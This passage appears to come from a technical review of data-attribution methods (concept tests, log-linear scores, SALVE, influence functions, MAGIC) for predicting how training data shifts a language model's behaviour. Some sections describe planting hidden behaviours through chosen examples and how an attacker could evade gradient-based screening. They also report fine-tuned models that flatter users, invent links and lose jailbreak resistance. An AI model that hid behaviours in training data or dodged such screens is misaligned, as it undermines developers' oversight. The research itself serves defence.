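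Bhalla and colleagues developed a method that needs no predefined list of traits to find what a model learns from a dataset. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as refusal or bold text, although nobody specified the concepts in advance.

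The method works on preference data, in which each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The more accurate of its two versions has five steps:

1. Run both answers through the model and record which features are active in each.
2. Group features that tend to occur together, because the autoencoder often splits one concept into many narrow features.
3. Group the examples by the concepts in their answers, ignoring which answer was preferred.
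4. For each example i and concept m, compute a score u_im. A feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise, and u_im is the average over the concept's features.
5. For each group of examples k, compare the average score inside the group with the average outside it:

D_km = mean(u_im, i in k) − mean(u_im, i not in k)

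The method then tests each difference statistically and keeps only those with the same sign in two separate halves of the data. Finally, an LLM reads samples and describes each concept.

Suppose refusal scores −0.40 in a group of examples about weapons and +0.05 elsewhere. Then D = −0.45, so training on the data would make the model refuse less often when the subject is weapons. Comparing with other groups is necessary because preferred answers are often longer, which makes many concepts more common in them.

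The researchers applied the method to Dolci, a public preference dataset, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it with DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the concepts actually changed (R² = 0.9). The other version, which starts from groups of similar prompts, reached an R² of 0.58. Many of its groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. However, this version can find problems that an overall comparison would miss.

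The tests showed that some examples in Dolci rewarded complying with unsafe requests. The trained model did become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Other examples rewarded giving flattering answers to speculative physics questions and adding links to answers on sensitive topics. Most of the links the trained model produced were invented.

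Bhalla and colleagues used the same kind of features for the prediction and the result, and they measured the result on prompts from Dolci itself. The figure of 0.9 therefore shows only that the method can predict what a model learns within the range of its training data. The jailbreak tests are better evidence about side effects, but they cover only one behavior. The method can also miss a trait that produces no recognizable concept in the answers, as may happen when number sequences transmit a preference.

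This method nevertheless fits learning from user feedback best, because it identifies what distinguishes rewarded answers from the rest. An operator would have to adapt it, since thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rarely come in pairs for the same prompt. Bhalla and colleagues built a variant for unpaired data and used it to find a larger group of questionable fan fiction in an earlier stage of the same training data.

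### The log-linear score

The log-linear score needs only the model's output probabilities. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, define it as

s(x, y) = log p(y | trait prompt, x) − log p(y | x)

The operator runs each example through the model with a trait prompt, such as "You really love owls", and again without it. A positive score means the trait makes the example's answer more likely. For preference data, the operator subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score.

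The theory behind the score is that a model's log-probabilities have a simple structure:

log p(y | prompt, x) ≈ φ(prompt) · ψ(x, y)

Here φ and ψ turn the system prompt and the example into vectors of about 10,000 numbers. The score is approximately [φ(trait) − φ(none)] · ψ(x, y), which measures how far the example points in the direction of the trait. In Syla and Li (2026), lecture notes with the same title, fine-tuning moves the model's default φ in a direction set by the sum of the examples' vectors. If thousands of examples each point slightly toward a trait, their sum can point strongly toward it. This assumes that ψ changes little during fine-tuning.

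A score of 0.02 means the trait makes an answer about 2% more likely, which no reader would notice. If the scores of ordinary examples have a standard deviation of 1, a single score of 0.02 can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. But the average of 10,000 independent scores has a standard error of 0.01, so a shift of 0.02 in the average begins to be detectable. The score is therefore better suited to large groups than to single conversations.

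Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the theory by scoring ordinary preference data and training models on the highest-scoring examples, without the trait prompt. They removed examples directly related to the trait. One trained model answered in Spanish, although its training data contained no Spanish. Others developed a preference for an animal or took on the persona of an evil ruler. The effects also carried over to other model families.

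These experiments are strong evidence that high-scoring examples can cause the behavior, but they do not establish how well the average score predicts the effect of a dataset that was not selected by score. They also reveal a danger, since someone who can choose which examples enter a training set could plant a behavior without writing any suspicious examples.

The score works less well for supervised fine-tuning. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning datasets are less varied and already point toward some other behavior. Ye and colleagues used this form of the score to select one dataset for each of the eight behaviors in DSSE-1, and only four of the datasets passed the final checks.

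The calculation doesn't require gradients or generated text. Checking 20 traits takes 21 passes through the model per example, one with each trait prompt and one with no trait prompt. Persona vectors take fewer passes for a long list of traits, but they require access to the model's inner layers.

### Behaviors that nobody has named

An operator must name a trait before building a persona vector or writing a trait prompt. Manipulating Data Features needs no named direction, but it detects only what its test questions measure. None of these three methods would have revealed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins unless someone had thought to check for it. A concept test might have revealed it if creature words were more common in preferred answers, but someone would still have had to notice the result in a long list and decide that it mattered.

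Researchers have not yet compared these methods on a broad set of surprising side effects. Ye and colleagues list persona vectors, Manipulating Data Features and concept tests among the methods that DSSE-1 could evaluate, but did not test them. Chen and colleagues did not include them in their forecasting benchmark either.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes SALVE, a method that searches for the trait prompt instead of requiring one. The researchers keep the model's weights fixed and train a soft prompt, a set of 128 adjustable vectors that replaces the system prompt, to make the dataset as probable as possible. They then ask the model to state its system prompt in words, and build a description sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that make the data most probable. In effect, they look for the prompt with the highest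 log-linear score.

The researchers tested SALVE on sets of 10,000 number sequences written by a model with a hidden preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt mentioned the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Given the recovered prompts, the model named the animal as its favorite 88% of the time, compared with 5% under its default prompt. An LLM that proposed prompts after seeing examples and scores never named the animal. SALVE also found signs of sycophancy and misalignment in real preference data that the researchers had selected with the log-linear score.

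SALVE sometimes found a trait in data that did not pass it on in training, which is a false alarm if the result is used to estimate Δ_B. But when Hu and colleagues changed the training method, for example by adjusting only the vectors that represent input tokens, some models did acquire the trait. Whether data is harmful can therefore depend on the training procedure. Each number dataset also came from a single hidden prompt, whereas a week of conversations with thousands of users may contain many weak tendencies that no single description would capture.

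## Influence functions: estimating one example's effect from gradients

An influence function estimates an example's counterfactual effect, Δ_B, from gradients, the same quantities that training uses to change the weights. The method's main advantage over reading an example's text or measuring its activations is that the gradient also depends on the example's rating or reward. The method originated in statistics in the 1970s. Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017, according to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

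### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has reached weights θ that minimize J, the total loss on the existing data. The slope at a minimum is zero, so ∇J(θ) = 0. If the operator adds a new example z with a small weight ε, the minimum moves to θ_ε, where

∇J(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

For a small move, ∇J(θ_ε) is approximately H(θ_ε − θ). H is the curvature of the training loss, a matrix of second derivatives that gives the rate at which each slope changes as each weight moves. Its technical name is the Hessian. Solving for the move gives

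θ_ε − θ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1 gives the new example the same weight as each old one. Multiplying by the slope of the behavior measure B turns the movement of the weights into a change in behavior:

Δ_B(z) ≈ −∇B(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The result is the example's influence score. The last factor, ∇L(z, θ), is the example's gradient, and training on the example moves the weights in the opposite direction. H⁻¹ adjusts the size of this movement, so the weights move little where the loss on the existing data curves steeply but can move far where it is nearly flat. ∇B is the change in B for a small change in each weight.

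The model does not need to have trained on z, because the formula uses only the slope of z's loss at the current weights. Researchers usually use the formula to estimate the effect of removing examples from the training data, which reverses the sign. An operator can also apply it to a new conversation before the model trains on it.

B must change smoothly with the model's weights, and the percentage of requests fulfilled does not. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every yes-or-no outcome the same, so the gradient is zero. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had this problem with pass-or-fail grammar tests in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They replaced the pass rate with a smooth function of the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong sentences. For the coding assistant that sometimes helps with requests it should refuse, an operator could similarly compare the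 log-probabilities of a compliant answer and a refusal.

The reward enters through the loss L, which in the simplest form of reinforcement learning is −r log p(y | x), where r is the reward and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. If a user gives a thumbs-down (r = −1) instead of a thumbs-up (r = 1), the influence score changes sign, even though the text is identical. An operator can also score an example before discarding it. Scoring Cursor's broken tool calls with a negative reward should have shown that keeping those examples would make broken calls rarer.

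### A worked example

For example, a model with one weight, y = θx, has the training points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The loss on each point is ½(y − θx)², and the best fit is θ = 1. Each point adds x² to the curvature, so the total curvature is H = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14.

The candidate example is (2, 4). The model predicts 2 where the example has 4, so the gradient is −2 × (4 − 2) = −4. The formula predicts that adding the example will raise θ by 4/14 = 0.286. If B is the model's prediction at x = 5, then ∇B = 5 and the predicted rise in B is 1.43.

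Refitting the line to all four points gives θ = 22/18, so θ actually rises by 4/18 = 0.222 and B by 1.11. The prediction was too high because the formula omits the 4 that the new point adds to the curvature.

This error grows quickly as the operator adds copies. For k copies, the predicted rise is 4k/14 and the true rise is 4k/(14 + 4k).

| Copies of (2, 4) | Predicted rise in θ | True rise in θ |
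|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 2.86 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 28.6 | 0.97 |

The true rise can never reach 1, because at θ = 2 the model would fit the new point exactly and learn nothing more from it. But the formula scores each copy as if it were the only one, and a group's predicted effect is the sum of its members' scores.

Similarly, the sum of the scores for 50 near-identical conversations in which an assistant gives in after refusing may greatly overstate their joint effect. The sum still has the right sign in this case, so an operator can use it to find groups of examples that shift the model's behavior in the same direction, even when each score is too small to attract attention.

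Adding up the estimated effects of individual examples can also understate their combined effect. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, describe earlier evidence that safe behavior occupies a "safety basin" in the space of possible weights and can collapse abruptly at its edge. Gradients measured well inside the basin don't indicate where that edge is.

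### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, that the change is small, and that H has an inverse. The line-fitting example meets the first and last conditions exactly, but ten copies are too large a change. Language models generally meet only the small-change condition. As Sindlinger and colleagues explain, developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling, and the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions. Computing H⁻¹ would require dividing by zero in a flat direction.

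Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, describe the usual repair. It replaces H with G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation whose curvature is never negative, and adds a small positive number λ in every direction:

H_λ = G + λI

The added number, called damping, limits how far the weights can move where the loss is flat. In the line-fitting example, λ = 2 would change the predicted rise from 4/14 to 4/16.

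These repairs also change what the score estimates. Both Dai and colleagues and Sindlinger and colleagues cite 2022 work by Bae and others, who found that influence functions for neural networks approximate what they called the proximal Bregman response function, rather than retraining without the example. This function describes roughly how the current model would respond if the example counted slightly more, while its other predictions and its weights stayed close to where they are. Dai and colleagues therefore treat their scores as a measure of sensitivity to extra weight on a sentence rather than a direct prediction of retraining.

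This matters a great deal to someone tracing how a finished model learned a fact. It matters less for a small update to a deployed system, because that update also starts from the current weights and moves them a short distance. For one plain training step of size η on the example, the change in B is approximately

B(θ − η∇L(z, θ)) − B(θ) ≈ −η∇B(θ)ᵀ∇L(z, θ)

This version requires only a small training step, not a loss minimum or an inverse Hessian. It becomes less accurate over many steps, and popular training algorithms such as Adam rescale the step for each weight.

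### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries. The simplest solution is to leave it out and use the dot product of the two gradients, as in the one-step formula. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up such products over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

TracIn(z) = −Σ_t η_t ∇B(θ_t)ᵀ∇L(z, θ_t)

The model has not yet trained on a new example, so an operator would use only the current checkpoint. This shortcut, known as Grad-Dot, ignores how strongly the existing data constrain each weight.

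Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC) keeps an approximation of H. It treats each layer of the network separately and represents the layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices:

H_layer ≈ A ⊗ S

A is the matrix of average products between pairs of the layer's inputs, and S is the corresponding matrix for the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of A multiplies the whole of S. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while A and S together have 34 million. A refinement called EK-FAC makes another pass through the training data to correct the estimated strength of the curvature in each direction.

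In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models for the first time. They found that high-scoring examples often resembled the test text in wording more than in meaning, although the matches became more abstract in larger models.

Random projection reduces the size of the gradients. Heo and colleagues calculate that one gradient from an 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 GB, so storing gradients for 10,000 conversations would take 160 TB. Multiplying each gradient by a suitable random matrix shortens it to perhaps a few thousand numbers and approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. TRAK, from 2023, makes its curvature correction after this projection, when the curvature matrix is small enough to invert. LESS, from 2024, works with the gradients of a LoRA adapter. It rescales them as Adam would, projects them and selects the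 examples most similar to a target task.

Heo and colleagues used the data to choose which directions to keep, instead of choosing at random, and stored one bit for each. On models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, their method used under 16 KB per example and was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much space. But for the large models, they measured agreement with uncompressed influence scores, not with the results of retraining.

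### Scoring new examples as they arrive

To screen a stream of data, an operator does not have to store the examples' gradients at all. The part of the formula that depends on B is the same for every example, so the operator can compute it once:

s = H⁻¹∇B(θ), then Δ_B(z) ≈ −sᵀ∇L(z, θ)

Each new conversation then takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, plus a dot product for each behavior. Checking 20 behaviors with the log-linear score would instead take 21 passes. The operator can delete the conversation's gradient after computing the dot products. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library, has a mode that works this way, scoring training sequences against fixed queries and saving only the scores. But without compression, the 20 stored vectors for an 8-billion-weight model would fill 320 GB. The operator also has to recompute them when the weights change.

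Screening can happen during the training step, which already computes gradients. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) recorded compressed gradients for individual examples while training LoRA adapters. This added 2.6% to the training time for a model with 1 billion weights and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, went further and used the scores to drop examples before each weight update. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions to make it better at summarizing chats. At every step they compared each example's gradient with the gradient on a small set of chat summaries, and removed the lower-scoring half of the batch. The final perplexity on summaries, a measure of error, was 5.11 when they selected examples separately for each layer and 6.31 when they trained on everything. An operator could replace the summaries with a safety test, but the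 filter acts in the middle of a training step, so a person would have no time to review its decisions.

The same software ran Grad-Dot, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion weights using four H200 GPUs, so model size alone does not rule out the method.

### Concept Influence

Usually B is the loss on one or more test answers. This makes a score sensitive to the particular words in those answers, even when the operator cares about something more general, such as flattery. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the test answer with a direction v in activation space, such as a persona vector. The quantity to predict becomes f_v(x) = v · a(x), the extent to which the activations a on a test input x point along v:

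Δ_v(z) ≈ −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

In one case, a fine-tuned model's answer encouraged violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", traced it to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The formula also shows how influence is related to persona vectors. If the operator drops H and ignores how weights affect activations, the formula reduces to how far training on z would push the activations along v. Replacing this push with the difference between the training answer and the model's own answer gives the projection difference, the screening measure for persona vectors. This replacement is more a plausible analogy than a derivation, but it suggests why the projection difference, which takes less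 compute, often works.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. An LLM judge then scored the models for "evil" and sycophancy.

Concept Influence separated the data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Projection methods did well on opinions and medical advice, which resemble the test questions, but were much less reliable on the mathematics data. For insecure code, training on the full dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the highest-ranked examples produced a score about ten times as high. Testing a model trained on the full batch would therefore have shown almost no sign of harm,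 although some of the examples could do considerably more harm when used alone.

The ranking was different on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The simplest method, which projects each example's activations onto v, worked best. When fine-tuned on the 5% of the data this method rated safest, the model again scored 67 for instruction following but 0.8 for evil.

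That simple filter took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, and the projection difference took 142. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, about the same as an ordinary influence function, not counting the time to estimate H. At that speed, 10,000 conversations would take 3 hours and 15 minutes. The formula also takes its gradients from the trained model, while the projection methods use the model before fine-tuning. The experiments therefore support using Concept Influence to diagnose a finished model more than using it to screen data in advance.

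### The size of the gradient

An influence score depends on the direction of an example's gradient as well as its size. The size alone also contains information, and needs no choice of B. For one plain training step, to a first approximation,

|Δ_B| ≤ η‖∇B(θ)‖ · ‖∇L(z, θ)‖

An example with a small gradient therefore cannot move any behavior very far by itself, including behaviors that nobody has thought to test.

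Bach and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples with large gradients reduces a model's safety more, even when the data are harmless. They computed the gradient size for each of 15,000 ordinary instruction-and-answer pairs from Dolly, a public dataset. They then fine-tuned two models on different selections of 3,000 examples. The table shows how often attack prompts succeeded afterward.

| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
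|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The researchers then trained models on four tasks in sequence, keeping the 20% of each batch with gradients closest to the median. Attacks on Qwen2.5 succeeded 10.2% of the time on average, compared with 31.1% for random selections of the same size and 36.7% for training on everything. For Llama the figures were 18.3%, 31.9% and 44.2%, with large variation between training stages. Choosing the smallest gradients preserved more safety but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

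Large gradients often came from examples with very short answers, such as classifications, where the model would normally have written more. Bach and colleagues suspect that training on these examples moves a model back toward its state before safety training. Capping the size of each gradient update hardly helped, leaving the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 at 31.2%, so the direction of these gradients probably matters too.

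The selection added 51% to the computation. It also discards 80% of the data, which may include many of the surprising corrections an operator wants the system to learn from, because surprising answers tend to produce large gradients. An attacker could get around the filter with many examples whose gradients are moderate in size and point in the same direction.

Gradient direction does not always add useful information. In Nautival's tests for planted backdoors and mislabeled examples, full gradient attribution did no better than gradient size or activation similarity.

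### Tests against retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples contain what a model learned from them. They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained either a particular grammatical construction or a fact linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They kept the test questions that only the model with the full data got right, and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each question were among those removed.

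The best methods reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", 51% for two other constructions and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, they reached 35% with one collection of text and 26% with Wikipedia. Even the lowest of these scores is far better than picking at random from 5 million sentences. But BM25, an ordinary keyword-ranking formula, found the reflexives with 100% precision. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three influence methods, and the version that dropped H was the weakest.

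Many of the apparent misses were related to the question. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in its top ten mentioned only one of the two names. Such a sentence might have affected the answer, even though an operator reading it would see no reason to suspect that.

Dai and colleagues tested this possibility for grammar. They trained small models, with 67 million weights, on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 constructions, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not contain the construction and trained again. Accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This was true for every construction and all five starting models, and the median extra drop was about 12 points.

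The effect was also specific. Removing the sentences chosen for one construction lowered accuracy on that construction by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3. Influence scores can therefore find groups of examples that affect a particular behavior and that a content filter would miss. The groups were large, though, at 2.5% of the data, so the result does not show that a single sentence's score is accurate.

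Liu and colleagues tested influence scores for single examples. They further trained three models, with 124 million to 7 billion weights, on 512 short passages. They then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out one passage each time, and measured how the loss changed on 64 other passages. They compared the ranking by influence score with the ranking by measured change, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the smallest model, AdamW-influence, which adapts influence scores to a widely used version of Adam, scored 0.845, and MAGIC scored 0.833. Both methods follow the training run rather than using only the final weights.

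These correlations are high, but they do not show how accurate a score from the current weights would be for a new conversation, which no training run has included yet. A correct ranking also does not give the size of each effect, which an operator would need to accept or reject a conversation on its score alone.

The true effect of one example can also be short-lived. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) trained 32 small models from scratch, in groups that were identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, some of the models saw a 194-token passage once. Fifty steps later, these models gave each token in the passage a probability about 4% higher than models that had seen a different passage. By the end of training, the difference was no longer detectable.

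### Repeated examples and disagreement between methods

Logs from a deployed system contain many near-duplicates, as well as conversations that look alike but teach different things. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods under both conditions. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the model could have learned them only from known documents. They measured recall, the share of those documents that each method ranked at the top.

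When each fact about an invented function appeared in one document, TRAK's recall was about 0.9. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding documents that copied the format of the test question but covered something else reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. An attacker who spreads a behavior over many varied conversations could therefore make it harder to trace the examples that caused it.

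Part of the problem is that only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes their signal. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Once the model has learned a fact, p is close to 1 and the gradient almost disappears. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one of the hardest settings, Grad-Dot's recall rose from 0.01 to 1.00.

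Removing the factor also helped on an existing benchmark, where the researchers deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. For TRAK, the drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40%, so the method became much better at finding the documents that mattered. For screening, however, there is a reason to keep the factor. Training on a token the model already predicts with near certainty will change the model little, and a score meant to predict an update should reflect this.

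Combining a method that needs little compute with one that needs more is also hard, because different methods can rank the same examples differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, covering seven base models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with those from text embeddings. Even among gradient methods, including H changed the full ranking substantially, although one method's scores could help predict which of two examples another would rank higher.

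The study did not retrain models to find out which rankings were right. It suggests that an operator who uses keyword search or text similarity to choose conversations for gradient calculations may discard many that would have received high influence scores. For the first pass, Schoenegger and Roth recommend a method of the same kind that needs less compute, such as plain gradient dot products before a method that includes curvature.

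## Attribution that follows the whole training run

An influence score uses gradients at one set of weights, or at a few checkpoints. But an update takes many training steps, and later steps can strengthen or erase an example's effect. Another group of methods tracks that effect through every step to the finished model.

These methods give each training example a multiplier m_i on its loss. A multiplier of 1 leaves the example as it is, and 0 removes it. If nothing else about training changes, the final behavior is a function of the multipliers:

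f(m) = B(A(m))

A(m) is the model that training produces with those multipliers. Anyone who knew f could find the effect of any group of examples by setting that group's multipliers to 0.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, estimated such a function by brute force. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, and recorded how clearly each one favored the right label for each test picture. Then they fitted a linear regression for every test picture:

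f(m) ≈ b₀ + Σ_i b_i m_i

The coefficient b_i estimates the effect of training picture i. For new random halves of the training data, the regression's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual results. The predictions also held when the researchers chose which pictures to remove. For half of the test pictures, they could make the classifier mislabel the picture by removing fewer than 200 chosen training pictures, or 0.4% of the data.

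Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, so the whole set took about 59 GPU-days. Training a small adapter for a language model might take half an hour, and at that rate 300,000 runs would take 17 years on one GPU.

### Differentiating through training

A metagradient gives the slope of f without any retraining on subsets. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, define it as the gradient of a trained model's output with respect to choices made before training. Here those choices are the multipliers, so the metagradient has one entry per example:

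g_i = ∂f/∂m_i, with every multiplier at 1

Two steps of gradient descent are enough to show the idea. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which starts at 0, and the loss on an example with target y is ½(θ − y)². Training takes one step of size 0.5 on example 1, with target 4, and then one on example 2, with target 6:

θ₁ = 0.5 · m₁ · 4 = 2m₁

θ₂ = θ₁ + 0.5 · m₂ · (6 − θ₁) = 2m₁ + 3m₂ − m₁m₂

With both multipliers at 1, the final weight is 4. If B is the final weight, then g₁ = 2 − m₂ = 1 and g₂ = 3 − m₁ = 2. Example 1 moved the weight by 2, but the next step erased half of that.

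At the final weight of 4, the loss on example 1 has a slope of zero. A score based only on the finished model's gradients would therefore be 0, even though the example raised B by 1.

The metagradient correctly predicts that B will fall by 1 without example 1 and by 2 without example 2. If both are removed, it predicts a fall of 3, but the true fall is 4. The linear estimate omits the term m₁m₂, which makes each example's effect depend on the other.

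### How MAGIC works

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, used metagradients to predict what would happen if training data were missing. The method has five steps:

1. Train the model with all randomness fixed, including the order of the data, and save its state at a few points. The state includes any running averages that the training algorithm keeps, as Adam does.
2. Compute a_T = ∇B(θ_T), the slope of B with respect to the final weights.
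3. Go back through training one step at a time. To recover a state that is not in storage, load the nearest earlier one and repeat the training steps from there.
4. At each step, work out how a slightly larger multiplier on each example in the batch would have changed B through that step, and add the result to the example's total.
5. Convert the slope of B after the step into its slope before the step, and continue to the start of training.

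For plain gradient steps, the calculation in steps 4 and 5 is

g_i ← g_i − η a_{t+1}ᵀ∇L_i(θ_t)

a_t = (I − ηH_t) a_{t+1}

H_t is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. The formula for g_i resembles TracIn's, but it uses a_{t+1}, the slope of the final B, instead of the slope of B at the time of the step. It therefore accounts for everything later training does to the example's effect.

The replay in step 3 uses Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm. It divides the run into k segments, saves the training state at the start of each, and divides a segment again when it needs the states inside it. For a run of T steps, it stores on the order of k·log_k(T) states and goes through training 1 + log_k(T) times. With k = 10 and T = 1,000, it stores about 30 states instead of 1,000 and goes through training four times.

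The result is one number per example, and the estimated effect of a group is the sum of its members' numbers:

Δ_B(S) ≈ Σ_{i∈S} g_i

A single backward pass therefore covers every possible subset. In the coding assistant example, it would produce 10,000 numbers, and the operator could add up the 50 for the conversations in which the assistant gave in. But the pass starts from the slope of one behavior measure B, so each additional measure needs its own pass. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that a pass takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model. A measure that averages over 200 test requests still needs only one pass if it changes smoothly with the weights, because the average has a single slope.

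Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the multipliers. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training procedures often gave infinite or useless metagradients. They fixed this for an image classifier with changes such as wider layers and a smaller final output, though accuracy fell slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom found a simpler solution, which is to train for a few hundred steps before the part of the run they want to explain. An update to a deployed model starts after far more training than that, so it may be one of the easier cases.

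### The linear datamodeling score

The usual test of these predictions is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers remove a random set of examples, such as 1% of the data, retrain the model and measure B. They repeat this for many random sets, predict each result with the attribution method, and compare the two rankings:

LDS = rank correlation (predicted B, actual B)

A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

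With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, while earlier methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions with an adapter, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The sizes of its predictions were also close to correct, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by a factor of at least ten. *Bergson* repeated the test on GPT-2 with 400 retrained models and got a score comparable to the original.

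MAGIC's scores fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because the linear estimate is accurate only near the original run. The test also somewhat favors MAGIC because it fixes the starting weights and data order. It therefore measures predictions about one particular run, while the earlier methods estimate an average over many possible runs.

*Small edits, large models* (2026), which applies MAGIC to the effect of a small set of documents on a language model's values, warns that scores depend on the order of the documents. A single run's scores can contain noise that the method's own validation does not reveal. Because the counterfactual effect Δ_B is an average, an operator would need to repeat the whole calculation with several random orders and average the results.

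Removing random groups of examples is also an easier test than removing the groups an operator cares about most, such as near-identical conversations. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, points out that adding up examples' separate scores can work well for random groups but badly for closely related examples. So a high LDS is not evidence that MAGIC would correctly predict the effect of removing a group of near-identical conversations.

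### Measuring many behaviors together

A replay can start from a mixture of several queries' slopes, in which case it returns the same mixture of their metagradients. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, used this to estimate the metagradients of 500 queries from 50 or 100 replays. After each replay, they made another pass forward through training to measure how much of each query's metagradient the mixture had captured.

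The researchers developed two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE is designed to reconstruct the metagradients, and SPELL is designed to rank retrained models correctly for every query. The table shows the LDS for 500 queries after the researchers removed 1% of the data. They used an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights, which they fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

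| Method | Replays | CIFAR-10 | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

SPELL kept about half of MAGIC's score with a fifth as many replays. MAGE with 100 replays reconstructed the CIFAR-10 metagradients with a relative error of 16%, but its LDS was only 0.34. The error measure gives the most weight to queries with large metagradients, so it can be low even when predictions for many other queries are poor. An operator with 20 important behaviors would do better to run 20 separate replays than to rely on a sketch of this quality.

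Gunn proposes a scheme that lets the operator choose B after training. It stores higher-order derivatives of the whole training run in random directions, and can later use them to predict how any smooth measure would change without a given group. These derivatives include interactions such as m₁m₂. For an error of ε, the scheme takes roughly 1/ε² times as much compute as ordinary training and needs storage for about 1/ε² models, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An error of 0.1 would mean a factor of about 100. The guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, which Gunn has checked only in small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

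### Where the errors come from

MAGIC differentiates the exact training procedure, but some other methods that follow a training run use a simplified version of it. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced these methods' errors to three sources: a mismatch between the formula and the real training procedure, the linear approximation, and, least importantly, small numerical differences between runs.

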